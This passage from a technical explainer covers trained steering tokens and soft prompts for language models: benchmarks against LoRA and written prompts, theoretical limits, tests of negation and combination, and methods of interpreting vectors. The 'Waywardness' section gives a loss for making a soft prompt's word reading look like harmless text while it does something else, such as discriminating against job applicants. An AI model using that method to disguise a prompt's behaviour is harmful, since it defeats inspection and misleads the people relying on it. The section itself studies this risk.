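| New token | 53.0 | 95.5% | 6.1 | 69.2% |
| LoRA | 346.3 | −16.5% | 5.7 | 60.3% |

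For the short-answer token, the calculation is (53.0 − 303.1) / (41.2 − 303.1) = 250.1 / 261.9, or 95.5%. The written prompt in the table is the instruction that produced the training data, now given to Mistral itself. This prompt works as well as the token for controlling length and clearly better for writing for children, which involves vocabulary, tone and choice of examples together.

LoRA's score is negative because some of the fine-tuned model's answers repeated themselves until they hit the 2,000-token limit, which raised the mean length above the default. The median answer had 75.5 words. Park and colleagues convert this to 86.9% of the gap, though that compares LoRA's median with the means of the default and training answers. They also report that even the LoRA answers that ended normally tended to be longer than those produced with the trained token.

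Park and colleagues conclude that tokens outperform LoRA "under a matched training setup", but say they didn't look for the best LoRA settings. I put more weight on the second statement, because the same settings don't suit two such different methods equally well. Their learning rate of 0.0001 is ten times what Africa and Holmes use for LoRA, and a model that loops until its output is cut off usually needs its training fixed. The experiment shows that a token can work well with little tuning, but it doesn't establish that tokens steer better than a properly trained LoRA.

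Answer quality hardly differed between the methods. GPT-4o-mini also rated accuracy and relevance, and every method had a median of 9 out of 10, with the default model slightly ahead on average. Training the token took 50 to 54 minutes per pass through the data on one Nvidia L4, a modest data-centre chip, while LoRA took 80 to 89. The token has 832 times fewer numbers to train, but the time saving is much smaller because both methods have to run the whole network forwards and backwards.

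### Written prompts against other steering methods

Written prompts are hard to beat, so matching one is a respectable result. Wu and colleagues compared a dozen ways of detecting or steering concepts on two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They used 500 concepts, ten test requests per concept, and the same 0-to-2 score. For each concept, a language model wrote the prompt, and the trained methods learned from 144 examples, half of which showed the concept. The table shows the average results for each model.

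| Method | How it steers | 2B model | 9B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written prompt | Adds an instruction | 0.71 | 1.07 |
| LoReFT | Trains small edits to activations | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | Trains all weights | 0.68 | not tested |
| LoRA | Trains low-rank changes to weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Trains one direction to detect and steer | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | Adds the average difference between activations with and without the concept | 0.24 | 0.24 |
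| Sparse autoencoder | Adds a direction from a ready-made catalogue of the model's features | 0.16 | 0.17 |
| Supervised steering vector | Adds one vector trained on the wanted answers | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Fine-tuning steers the smaller model almost as well as written prompts do, but it does much worse than prompts on the larger model, presumably because the larger model follows instructions better. The vector methods did worse even though Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths for each concept and kept the best. Fine-tuning had only 72 positive examples per concept, so more data might have brought its results closer to those of prompting.

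AxBench includes no trained input embeddings. Hewitt and colleagues' score of 1.79 isn't comparable with the scores in this table because they used a newer model, different requests and five concepts. The written prompt scored 1.82 in their tests.

The supervised steering vector in the last row scored near zero, although it, like a trained embedding, is a single vector trained to make the wanted answers likely. It may have scored poorly because such vectors are hard to train. The blog post *Training Prompt-only Steering Vectors in a Principled Manner* (Bao, 2026) reports that they need a carefully chosen learning rate and starting value, and that a vector was useless when its strength was fixed at 1 and only its direction was trained. An input embedding seems easier to train, possibly because the frozen layers are already trained to process word embeddings.

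### What input vectors can and cannot do

These experiments all involve things the model could already do, such as Gemma writing one sentence or flattering. They don't test whether a trained vector can teach a model something new.

In 2021, trained embeddings seemed to be limited by their capacity. Li and Liang found that performance fell significantly when they trained only input embeddings and not vectors in the deeper layers, so they ranked trained embeddings below prefix tuning in expressive power. Lester and colleagues' success with the largest T5 suggests that scale can make up for some of this gap. Both results come from models that predate today's instruction-following ones, and neither shows where the limit is.

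Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, locate it in attention, the step in which each position in the text gathers information from other positions. Position i computes a score s(i, j) for every position j it can see, and softmax turns the scores into weights:

a(i, j) = exp s(i, j) / Σ exp s(i, r)

where the sum covers all visible positions r. The output at position i is a sum of vectors computed from those positions, each multiplied by its weight. Now put one trained vector in front of the text. It adds a term to the sum in the denominator and leaves the numerator alone. If position i gives the trained vector a weight of a₀, then

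new a(i, j) = (1 − a₀) × a(i, j)

new output = a₀ × b + (1 − a₀) × old output

where b depends only on the trained vector. Suppose a word gives 60% of its attention to one earlier word and 20% to another, and the prefix takes half of everything. The two now get 30% and 10%, still three to one. The prefix has pushed the output towards b, but it can't make the word prefer the other neighbour. Fine-tuning can, because it changes how the model computes the scores.

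This proof covers a single attention layer. By the next layer, b has mixed into the vectors for the user's words, so their attention scores for one another change. Petrov and colleagues show that, in a simplified network, the prefix can shift a pair's score based on either word individually, but it can't add a new rule that depends on the combination of the two.

They tested the idea on tiny transformers, using prefix tuning so that any failure would also apply to soft prompts. A one-layer model trained to sort digits in ascending order got 91% of sequences right. Full fine-tuning taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy, while a prefix scored 0%. But when a model was trained on four tasks (ascending, descending, add one, add two) with no indication of which to perform, a prefix could select any of them with at least 90% accuracy. In a deeper model, a prefix could also combine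 two tasks, sorting the digits and adding one, with 93% accuracy. It reached only 1% accuracy on counting how often each digit occurs, which none of the four tasks requires.

A LoRA with exactly as many trainable parameters as a 12-vector prefix learned the counting task to 92%, while the prefix got 0%, so a shortage of parameters doesn't explain that last failure. The one-layer proof can't fully explain it either, because this LoRA changed only the layers between the attention steps, not the attention weights. Unlike the prefix, the LoRA could change how the model processes the digits before the next attention step compares them.

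#### The same authors' reply to themselves

Petrov later tried to turn this limit into a general impossibility proof but, as he recounts in his thesis, *Universal In-context Approximation* (2025), proved himself wrong. In *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), Petrov, Torr and Bibi show that a single attention head with suitable fixed weights can approximate any continuous function on a sphere to any precision, given a long enough prefix. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) had already given a broadly similar construction, but Petrov objects that it effectively memorises every possible function in the weights and needs a deeper network for each gain in precision.

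The new proof is consistent with the old one. The prefix still can't change how the user's words attend to one another, but those words can attend to the prefix. In the new proof, the prefix works like a table of sample points and values, and the model blends the values of the points near each input.

This is a very inefficient way to compute anything. For a sphere of dimension m and an error ε, the bound on prefix length grows as ε^−(10 + 14m + 4m²), whereas an ordinary trained network needs about ε^−m parameters. For m = 10, these are ε^−550 and ε^−10. The bound may be loose, as Petrov says, but a much tighter one could still far exceed what an ordinary network needs.

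The larger problem is the requirement for "suitable fixed weights". Petrov considers the weights in his general construction highly unlikely to arise from training on real data. *Ask, and it shall be given* (2025) proves that some finite transformer can compute any computable function given the right prompt, but this too shows only that such a transformer exists. A review, *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures* (2025), adds that even when some prefix is guaranteed to approximate a function, training may not find it. *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers* (2026) also criticizes the reliance on particular weights and uses random ones instead.

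*Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) uses a different approach to show a limit of soft prompts. It treats a pretrained network as a Bayesian predictor, which uses its input as evidence about which of its training tasks the input comes from. In the paper's coin-flipping experiments, a soft prompt could bring the network to the best possible predictions for one coin, but not for a mixture of two, which requires changing the weights. That makes sense if a prompt acts as evidence, because more evidence narrows the network's predictions toward a single answer.

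#### How far the theory reaches

Hewitt and colleagues normally place their token after the question, where Petrov and colleagues say their own result need not hold. In a model that processes text from left to right, a later token can't change how the model has processed the question. But the token's activations in deeper layers depend on the question, so what it contributes to the answer varies between requests. It is still an open question whether this makes a vector at the end more powerful than one at the front.

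Evidence from full-sized models is thin. Bao trained Llama-7B to answer yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ test. The untouched model scored 38%, compared with 63% with steering vectors at a few prompt positions and 68.9% with LoRA. Since guessing would get about half the questions right, much of the gain from steering vectors probably came from answering in the expected format. Bao similarly concludes that these vectors help with format and probably can't add knowledge. They aren't input embeddings, so they are only loosely comparable to soft prompts.

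I think the evidence supports the cautious view that Petrov and colleagues offered at the start, that in practice a trained vector selects and combines skills the model already has. The universality proofs show that this is not a general law, but they give no reason to expect a real model to learn a new skill from a prefix.

### When to train a vector

Developers should use a written prompt first whenever someone can describe the behaviour and the model follows the description. A prompt takes a few minutes to write, anyone can read and correct it, and it works on models whose owners allow only text input. In most of the experiments above, the researchers had to write such a prompt anyway to produce the training data. A developer who has written one for this purpose should test it on the target model before training anything.

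Training an embedding is attractive when examples of the desired behavior are easier to get than a description of it. Hewitt and colleagues trained one token on answers that were more probable than a reference answer under a Gemini model. This quality is hard to describe in an instruction, and the training data came from measuring it rather than from a written prompt. Gemma's answers met the probability standard in 67% of test cases with the token and in 28% with five examples in the prompt.

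A trained token could also help a small model that follows instructions poorly, since the token can be trained on a stronger model's answers. It could also help a service that sends the same long instruction millions of times. The instruction used to produce the single-sentence data is about 60 words long, while the token's frame has five. That saving has to outweigh the work of getting training data, training for an hour or more on a suitable chip, and retraining whenever the underlying model changes.

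If no prompt gets the model to produce the behaviour, even one with good examples, a LoRA is more likely to work than a trained embedding. A LoRA takes somewhat more compute to train and needs its own settings, but it can change how the model processes the user's words, which a vector in the input can do only indirectly.

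## Testing new wordings, negation, combinations and other models

Most of the scores so far come from tests that put the token in the same sentence as in training, so they can't show whether it works like a word. The word "short" keeps its meaning in a new sentence, has the opposite effect after "not", and combines with "polite" without weakening either word's effect. A trained token might work only in its training sentence and do none of this, even if it closes 98% of the gap there.

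### New wordings

To test for this, a developer writes several sentences that were not used in training, runs the held-out questions with each, and compares the scores with the score in the training frame. A sharp fall suggests a switch. The developer should also test the untrained starting word in the same sentences, to provide a baseline.

Hewitt and colleagues ran such a test on five of their tokens, with wordings such as "Give me an answer which is ___" and "Answer in a ___ manner". They compared tokens trained in a single frame with tokens trained on their mixture of positive and negated frames. The table shows the average share of the gap closed. In rows with "not", a higher score means less of the negated behaviour.

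| Test | One frame | Mixture of frames | Mixture with norm penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original training frame | 101% | 94% | 106% |
| Other wordings | 75% | 96% | 105% |
| One token after "not" | 76% | 89% | 91% |
| Two tokens | 52% | 76% | 54% |
| Two tokens, one after "not" | 80% | 76% | 89% |

Tokens trained in one frame kept about three quarters of their effect in other wordings, far more than a pure switch would keep. Training on the mixture removed almost all of that loss. The 96% is somewhat inflated because "Give me an answer which is ___" was both a test sentence and part of the mixture. The mixture tokens also trained for about ten times as many steps, so the variety of sentences may not account for all of the improvement. The norm penalty helped in every row except the one for two tokens.

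In *Concept Tokens*, Sastre and Rosá (2026) make a token's training differ more from its later use by training it on definitions, without any examples of the behaviour. For a token meaning "hallucinations" (false statements that a model presents as fact), they had GPT-5 write 20 paragraphs defining the term and replaced all 102 occurrences of the word with the new token. They then trained the token's embedding to make the paragraphs more probable, keeping the rest of the model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, frozen. If such a token works in an instruction, it can't be because the instruction resembles a training request.

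They also trained a token on the Wikipedia article about the Eiffel Tower. With the token in place of the name, the model answered factual questions about the tower, joked about it and used it in analogies. A second token, trained on a 35-page article about an invented "Austral Tower" in Montevideo, worked only partly, because the model treated it as a famous tower in that city but made up names, dates and heights that contradicted the article. This token had to store new facts rather than just point to something the model already knew, as the first did, and a single vector stored few of them reliably.

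### Negation

A negation test needs three conditions: the token after "not", the token without "not", and no token at all. With only the first, a token that does nothing looks like a success. Hewitt and colleagues' negation scores have this weakness, because they are 100 minus the share of the gap closed, so a token with no effect would score 100%. However, the row above in the table shows that the tokens do have an effect without "not". The single-frame tokens closed 75% of the gap in new positive wordings and only 24% after "not", although they had never appeared next to "not" in training. The model evidently applied "not" to a vector trained in only one sentence, which is some of the best evidence that trained tokens behave like words.

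Sastre and Rosá tested negation on 1,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of trivia questions that often require combining two facts. The model had to answer from memory. The system prompt contained either "Do not generate ___" or "Generate ___", with the hallucination token in the gap, and Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted the answers.

| System prompt | Correct | Hallucinated | No answer | Correct share of answers given |
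|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 25.1% | 28.7% | 46.2% | 46.7% |
| Token negated | 17.6% | 21.9% | 60.5% | 44.6% |
| Token asserted | 16.5% | 31.2% | 52.3% | 34.6% |
| The word "hallucinations" negated | 15.5% | 19.1% | 65.4% | 44.8% |
| The same, with all the definitions | 17.5% | 21.6% | 60.9% | 44.8% |

Negating the token removed 68 hallucinated answers per 1,000 questions, but also 75 correct ones. The model declined to answer more often, but not specifically on the questions it would have got wrong. Deleting 27% of the model's ordinary answers at random would give the same number of refusals. On average, 18.4% of the questions would then have a correct answer and 21.1% a hallucinated one, both slightly better than with the negated token.

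Making answers correct is harder, because the model would have to find the right answer where it previously gave a wrong one. Selective refusal would still be useful, and it would raise the numbers in the last column. Sastre and Rosá suggest that the model can't predict well enough which of its answers will be wrong. The negated word and the full definitions did no better, so the limit probably lies in the model, not the token.

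Asserting the token raised hallucinations by only 2.5 points, and refusals rose here too. Mentioning the token at all may make the model more reluctant to answer. The experiment didn't test the instruction with an unrelated token in its place, so it's unclear how much of the effect has nothing to do with hallucinations.

The second behaviour they tested was recasting, a language-teaching technique in which the teacher repeats a learner's faulty sentence in correct form without pointing out the mistake. For example, the teacher answers "she like reading" with "She likes reading". Given 215 faulty sentences by Uruguayan schoolchildren, the model recast 62% with the token asserted, compared with 23% by default. With the plain word "recasting", it recast only 17%, because it mostly responded by correcting the children explicitly.

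Negation worked less well. When told to avoid the technique, the model still recast 20% of the sentences, hardly fewer than by default, while explicit corrections fell from 24% to 8%. In the "avoid" prompt, the token seems to have meant something closer to "correcting the learner" than to recasting. Counting all corrections together would have hidden this, because the total fell from 47% to 28%, which looks like successful negation.

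### Combinations

A good combination test prompts the model for two or more behaviours at once, with the tokens in every order, and measures how many answers show all of them. The test is strictest when the tokens never appeared together in training. When a combination fails, it is usually because one token suppresses the other's effect or because the result depends on which token comes first.

Hewitt and colleagues trained three tokens together for competing behaviours: short answers, answers with more numbers ("numerical"), and answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer ("likely"). The training data included requests for combinations, so this is an easier test than combining separately trained tokens. They compared the tokens with a prompt containing five examples of the requested combination. Each score is the share of answers that met the request or,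 for a combination, the harmonic mean of the shares that met each part of it.

| Requested | Five examples | Trained tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| Numerical | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Likely | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Short and numerical | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| Short and likely | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Numerical and likely | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| All three | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The examples did much better than the tokens on "short" alone, while the tokens did better on "likely" and on all three together. The tokens led clearly only when the request included "likely", which five examples can hardly convey. When all three were requested, 39% of the answers with the tokens were short, 47% numerical and 67% likely, so the numerical token had lost half the effect it had alone. The score averages these three rates, so it doesn't measure how many answers met all three conditions. That share can't exceed 39% for the tokens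 or 24% for the examples, and it could be much lower.

#### A trained word for "and"

Radevski and colleagues do count answers that satisfy all the requested behaviours at once. They first train a steering token for each behaviour by distillation from written instructions. Then they freeze those tokens and train a composition token, which goes between two of them to combine them. The teacher is again the frozen model, this time given two written instructions. An extra term in the loss keeps the composition token's embedding at right angles to those of the behaviours, so that it doesn't copy one of them.

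A program can check all 15 behaviours, which are five languages, four length ranges, three capitalisation styles and three sentence counts. The composition token was trained on pairs from 11 of them. The other four (German, title case, 70 to 90 words, three sentences) had their own tokens but never appeared with the composition token before the test. In the table, "new" combinations contain at least one of these four. The figures are the percentage of Qwen3-8B's answers that met every condition, averaged over all orders.

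| Method | Familiar pairs | New pairs | Familiar behaviours, three at once | New combinations of three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | 90.7 | 71.8 | 83.7 | 54.0 |
| Merged LoRAs | 81.5 | 44.8 | 58.4 | 17.6 |
| Steering vectors | 1.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| Tokens side by side | 81.3 | 62.1 | 59.6 | 33.2 |
| Tokens joined by the ordinary "and" | 82.9 | 66.4 | 68.8 | 47.1 |
| Tokens joined by the composition token | 90.9 | 76.9 | 83.1 | 59.5 |
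| Composition token plus instructions | 92.2 | 76.3 | 87.9 | 62.9 |

The composition token was trained only on pairs, but it raised scores on new combinations of three from 33.2% to 59.5%, so it learned something general. New combinations score lower under every method, partly because some are inherently awkward. For example, German capitalises all nouns, which interferes with title case.

Whether the tokens beat written instructions depends on the model. On new combinations of three behaviours, they lead by about 5 points on the two smaller Qwen models and by 3 on SmolLM3-3B, are level on the smaller Llama, and trail by 1 to 3 points on the larger Llama, OLMo and Gemma. Using both together beats instructions alone on all seven models. Results still vary with the order of the tokens. On Qwen3-8B, the best and worst orders of the same three tokens differ by 21 to 26 points on average (the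 paper gives both figures), compared with 15 to 18 for instructions. With four behaviours on Qwen3-14B, the difference reaches 60 points, and the tokens score 53.5%, compared with 64.4% for instructions.

#### Tokens for skills

In *Skill Neologisms*, Berthon, Astorga and van der Schaar (2026) compare a token used as a word with a soft prompt of the same size. They first taught a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, seven operations on strings of digits, such as sorting them or adding 1 to each, and froze it. Then they trained 20 vectors for each of two new operations. "Shift" moves the digits one place to the right, and "inverse polarity" replaces odd digits with 0 and even digits with 1. The vectors either replaced the operation's name in the request or preceded the whole request as an ordinary soft prompt. They also tested a third method, a rank-16 LoRA.

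All three methods were almost perfect at combining the new operation with operations that appeared in training. With operations left out of training, only the vectors in the word's position worked consistently. The soft prompt came second and LoRA last. The soft prompt and the vectors in the word's position had the same size and training data, so the position itself seems to help.

The requests used to train the token matter even more. When the inverse-polarity token was trained only on requests with a single operation, it scored 99% alongside the operation that leaves the digits unchanged, but 0% alongside adding or subtracting 1. Its average over six partner operations was 36%. Training on requests with up to three operations raised the average to 85%, even though the training data still excluded the partner used in each test. This parallels the result with mixed frames. A token trained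 only on its own may well fail when combined with other operations.

The model could already add 1 to every digit and replace odd digits with 1 and even digits with 0. Doing these in that order gives exactly the new operation, inverse polarity, so the result fits the view that a trained vector selects and combines existing skills.

The shift and inverse-polarity tokens also worked together without any joint training, and outperformed prompts with 10 to 100 examples of each operation. Berthon and colleagues repeated the test in ordinary language, asking Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to write short texts containing two forms of argument, modus ponens and the statistical syllogism. The two separately trained tokens together succeeded far more often than a LoRA or a soft prompt trained on either form. But the tokens had been trained on both forms between them, while each LoRA or soft prompt had been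 trained on only one. Berthon and colleagues did not report the obvious comparisons with two merged LoRAs or two soft prompts in a row. They say that such methods can't be combined without retraining, yet merged LoRAs satisfied 81.5% of familiar pairs in Radevski and colleagues' tests.

### Other models

A trained vector is specific to the model it was trained in, whereas a written prompt works, more or less, in any model that understands the language. This is because the numbers in an embedding have meaning only through the layers that process them. If someone reordered the numbers in every embedding in the same way and reordered the weights to match, the model would give exactly the same answers, but a vector trained before the change would no longer work. Models trained from different random starting points differ by far more than such a reordering, and if their embeddings have different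 lengths, the vector can't be inserted at all.

Wu, Wu and Mou (2023), in *Zero-Shot Continuous Prompt Transfer*, tested soft prompts that do fit another model. They trained prompts to make BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models, complete facts such as a person's place of birth, then moved the prompts from one model to the other. The transferred prompts had an accuracy of 0.1% to 0.5% in three cases and 6.3% in the fourth. Prompts trained on the receiving model reached 41% to 52%, and handwritten ones 20% to 32%.

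Some of the content can survive a translation. Su, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing*, projected soft prompts into another model's embedding space, and found that a transferred prompt also makes a good starting point for further training. Wu, Wu and Mou avoid training a projector by describing each vector through its similarity to words that both models share:

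r(v) = (cos(v, a₁), …, cos(v, a₈₁₉₂))

where the a's are the embeddings of 8,192 shared words. They then search the second model for a vector v′ whose list of similarities, computed with that model's embeddings of the same words, matches as closely as possible. The method assumes that a vector's position relative to familiar words is much the same in both models. It did better than trained projectors in their tests.

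Successive versions of one model may be closer to each other. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) trains one to three vectors to help Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that takes images as well as text, find objects in specialised images such as medical scans. Loaded unchanged into the newer Qwen3.5-9B, the vectors raised its average detection score by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale. The gain is small, and the researchers used scores on the test images to choose where in the input to place the transferred vectors. A transferred vector can therefore be of some use, but this result is too weak for a developer to count on.

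It is safer to keep the training examples and train a new vector for each new model. Words transfer between models more easily than vectors do. For example, Gemma generated "lack" as a synonym for the single-sentence token, and the word also shortens Gemini's answers.

### Random seeds and unrelated abilities

Two training runs that differ only in random seed can produce noticeably different vectors. With ten labelled images per task, *Your Model Already Knows* found a spread of 20% to 28% across seeds, more than with LoRA. The starting value also matters. When Berthon and colleagues started their inverse-polarity token from random numbers instead of the average embedding of known operations, its accuracy next to "subtract 1" fell from 86% to 0%. Its accuracy with four of the six partners hardly changed. As with Africa and Holmes's tokens, one good vector is therefore weak evidence that the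 method will produce another.

A frozen model keeps all its other abilities when the token is not in the prompt. *Your Model Already Knows* contrasts this with LoRA, which lowered the model's score on general questions about images by 35% at the rank that matched the soft prompt's accuracy, and by 56% at the highest rank. But detaching the LoRA restores the lost abilities.

Evidence is mixed on how the token affects the rest of the model's output. Radevski and colleagues had a language model rate the answers that met all conditions, and answers produced with tokens scored 4.9 out of 5, the same as those produced with written instructions. Sastre and Rosá's tutor was also supposed to ask a follow-up question, and it did so in 98% of its replies with the recasting token, compared with 63% when the prompt contained the full definitions. But the token also made the model "correct" 54% of the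 sentences that had no mistakes, compared with 8% by default and 90% with the definitions.

*Your Model Already Knows* gives the clearest example of damage from a soft prompt. It used soft prompts to adapt a frozen robot control model to three household tasks. They greatly improved its performance on the two tasks it could barely do. On the third, which it already did competently, the prompt overrode the existing skill, whereas LoRA improved it.

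### Tests to run before relying on a trained embedding

1. Try at least five sentences that training never used. Report the worst score along with the average, and run the same sentences with the untrained starting word.
2. Compare "not ___" with "___" and with no token. Check that the behaviour that disappears is the intended one.
3. If the aim is fewer bad answers, count the good answers and the refusals too.
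4. Combine the token with the other tokens and instructions that users are likely to add. Try every order, and count only answers that satisfy the whole request.
5. Train from at least three random seeds and two starting words, and report the spread.
6. With the token in the prompt, test unrelated tasks, tasks the model already does well, and requests where the behaviour would be out of place.
7. After any change of model, train a new vector and repeat the tests.

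## Reading an embedding from outside: nearest words, patched activations and translators

Developers can't discover everything a trained vector has learned by testing the model's answers. The training examples may have taught it a shortcut that no test covers, and someone who receives a soft prompt from a stranger may not even know its task. Researchers have therefore tried to describe trained vectors in words. They have compared the vectors with the embeddings of real words, copied the activations the vectors produce into a prompt that asks for a description, and trained a second model as a translator. Each method can recover part of the task, most often the names of its answer categories, but can also produce plausible text that has little to do with what the vector does.

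### Nearest words

A nearest-word reading needs only the trained vector and the embedding table. A program computes the similarity between the vector and every row of the table, then lists the tokens with the highest scores. For a soft prompt, it does this at each position, and the top token from each position, in order, forms a string that a person can try to read.

Which words count as nearest depends on the similarity measure. Lester and colleagues used the cosine, which compares only directions. The dot product, another common choice, equals the cosine multiplied by the norms of both vectors, so it favours tokens with long embeddings. For example, if a trained vector is (1, 1) and two words have embeddings (1, 0.8) and (3, 1), the first word has the higher cosine (0.99 against 0.89), but the second has the higher dot product (4 against 1.8).

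Lester and colleagues found that the five tokens nearest to a trained vector tend to be related in meaning. One vector lay closest to "Technology", "technology", "Technologies", "technological" and "technologies", and another to "entirely", "completely", "totally", "altogether" and "100%". The tokens nearest to random vectors did not form such clusters. Training may not have produced these clusters, however, because a vector that started as a copy of "technology" and barely moved would have the same neighbours.

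Their observation about class labels, the words the model has to answer with, is better evidence. Vectors that started as labels often stayed near them, which could again be left over from the starting point. But labels also turned up among the neighbours of vectors that had started from random numbers or random words. The neighbours can also hint at a task's subject matter. Prompts for BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, often lay near "science", "technology" and "engineering", and about a fifth of BoolQ's questions concern nature or science. However, the nearest words made little sense when read as sentences, and in long prompts several positions had the same neighbours.

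*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (Patel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) prints the nearest words of several 100-vector prompts for BoolQ, trained on a small T5. Most of the words are Romanian, one of the languages T5 learned to translate, but "yes" recurs throughout. The best soft prompt scored 62%, and the model without a prompt scored 38%. About 62% of the questions have the answer "yes", and the two scores add up to 100%, so the model probably answered "no" to nearly everything without the prompt and "yes" with it. If so, the recurring "yes" explains the prompt's entire effect.

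### Waywardness

Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, tested how misleading such a reading can get. They trained soft prompts for five classification tasks while pulling each prompt towards a text that had nothing to do with the task. Their loss has two terms:

loss = task loss + γ × (1/L) × Σ |pᵢ − eᵢ|²

Here L is the number of vectors in the prompt, pᵢ is the vector at position i, and eᵢ is the embedding of the i-th token of the chosen text. The second term grows as the vectors move away from these embeddings, and γ sets its weight. A higher γ gives a closer match to the text but lower accuracy. Khashabi and colleagues found that γ = 0.01 was a reasonable compromise for every task.

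They used GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, and 62 texts: 32 instructions for other tasks and 30 random sentences from the Pile, a large public text collection. For each text they also trained a prompt of the same length, from the same starting point, without the pull. The table shows averages over all texts and three random seeds. "Match" is the percentage word overlap between the nearest-word reading and the chosen text.

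| Task | Accuracy without the pull | Accuracy with the pull | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (is a film review positive or negative?) | 92.4% | 91.9% | 98.1% |
| SST-5 (the same on a five-point scale) | 50.3% | 49.3% | 94.2% |
| AGNews (which of four topics is a news item about?) | 88.1% | 87.3% | 97.4% |
| Subj (is a sentence subjective or objective?) | 90.5% | 89.2% | 95.9% |
| TREC (what type of answer does a question call for?) | 88.0% | 86.0% | 86.1% |

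The pull reduced accuracy by about 1.4% on average. With one prompt, the model graded film reviews as well as usual, even though the prompt's nearest words formed a line of C++ code that keeps a number within a range.

A soft prompt's nearest words can't tell a reader which task it performs. Many different soft prompts solve the same task about equally well, and their nearest words can match almost any text of the right length. For example, a prompt whose nearest words form an instruction to draw a conclusion from two given facts might sort news items, grade film reviews or separate opinions from facts.

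The geometry makes this less surprising. Let d be the distance between a word's embedding and the nearest other embedding. Every vector less than d/2 from the word's embedding has that word as its nearest. If nearness is measured by cosine or dot product instead, even doubling a vector's length doesn't change its nearest word. In GPT-2 Large, finding the nearest word reduces 1,280 numbers to one of 50,257 tokens. The model's layers receive all 1,280 numbers, and a difference too small to change the nearest word can grow from layer to layer.

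The pull reduced accuracy less in larger models. On SST-2, accuracy fell by 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and by 0.2% in the largest, with 1.5 billion. Khashabi and colleagues attribute this to the larger models' depth, which gives the input more influence. But larger models also have longer embeddings, which leave more room around each word, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. It also covers only one task and models that are tiny by current standards.

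Prompt length matters more for new tokens. With four vectors, the match fell below 60%, because such a short prompt has little spare capacity. A new token has one vector, so it may not carry an arbitrary reading as easily as a 14-vector prompt can. Current models have longer embeddings than GPT-2, which would make this easier, but the experiment didn't measure by how much.

### What waywardness leaves open

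Khashabi and colleagues had to search for these prompts by adding a pull towards an irrelevant text. Ordinary training has no such pull, so the nearest words to an ordinary prompt may still carry information, as the labels in Lester and colleagues' prompts did. Even with the pull, traces of the task remained. In a prompt for SST-5, "passive sheep" became "terrible sheep", and "terrible", which is one of the five labels, also appeared in the middle of the C++ code. In a prompt for AGNews, "and" became "Category". A reader who had the original text could compare it with the nearest words and learn something from the differences.

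The results also don't rule out better methods. Two prompts with the same nearest words but different tasks must differ in their numbers, and the model responds to that difference, so another method might be able to read it.

Khashabi and colleagues also pulled prompts towards true descriptions of the tasks, which reduced accuracy by a relative 1.6% on average, about as much as pulling them towards irrelevant texts did. They take this as further evidence for a stronger claim they sometimes make, that soft prompts "don't relate to the task being solved". But a soft prompt makes the model solve the task, so it must contain something relevant, even if its nearest words don't show it. GPT-2 is also poor at following written instructions, so lying near one was unlikely to help a prompt. The result might be different in a model trained to follow instructions.

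A seller could use nearest words to mislead customers about what a soft prompt does. Khashabi and colleagues imagine a company that sells a soft prompt for ranking job applicants and presents its nearest words, a harmless description of the task, as evidence of what it does. The prompt could still discriminate against a minority, and customers who tried it on a few applications might not notice. A dishonest seller could use the loss above to choose the description.

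### Prompts far from any word

Khashabi and colleagues kept their prompts close to real words, which is unusual. In *Soft prompting might be a bug, not a feature*, Bailey, Ahdritz and colleagues found that soft prompts occupy regions of the embedding space apart from those that contain natural language. They conclude that direct comparisons between the two can mislead. Nearest-word readings can fail because the nearest word may still be far from the vector, and because even a vector close to a word can do something unrelated to it.

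Patel and colleagues ask whether training could produce prompts that people can read, and they set two requirements. A reading should be faithful, meaning that it captures what the soft prompt does, and scrutable, meaning that a person can understand it. One of their measures of faithfulness is how much accuracy changes when the nearest words replace the vectors, and they report that this replacement loses the whole benefit of a soft prompt. They measure scrutability by perplexity, which is low for text to which a language model, here GPT-2 XL, assigns high probability.

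A prompt made of real tokens is faithful by construction, because the model receives exactly what the person reads. Patel and colleagues tried two methods for producing such prompts. PEZ trains a continuous vector but always tests its nearest real token. On BoolQ it did no better than no prompt, so they did not pursue it. RLPrompt trains a small network to write prompts and rewards it for their accuracy. Patel and colleagues added a reward for low perplexity and tested the result on SST-2 with DistilGPT2, a small version of GPT-2.

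| What training rewarded | Accuracy | Example prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 81% | Role Owner Media Widget profoundly |
| Accuracy and low perplexity | 71% | Buffer Response Pattern Cache absolutely |
| Low perplexity only | 50% | Site Style Set Style : |

The experiment shows a trade-off between accuracy and perplexity, but Patel and colleagues call it a fundamental trade-off between interpretability and performance. That goes beyond the evidence, because the middle prompt is ten points less accurate than the first and no easier to understand. They acknowledge that perplexity may be a poor stand-in for legibility. The experiment also involves only ordinary tokens, so it can't show how much accuracy a soft prompt would lose if it were made legible. It does show that someone can know exactly which words are in a prompt without understanding why it works.

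### InSPEcT: copying activations into a question

Nearest-word readings use only the input vectors and ignore everything the model does with them. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, let the model process the soft prompt and then have it put the result into words. Their method, InSPEcT, builds on Patchscopes, a technique for copying activations from one run of a model into another. It has four steps:

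1. Run the model on a soft prompt of n vectors and save the activations at one layer, the source layer.
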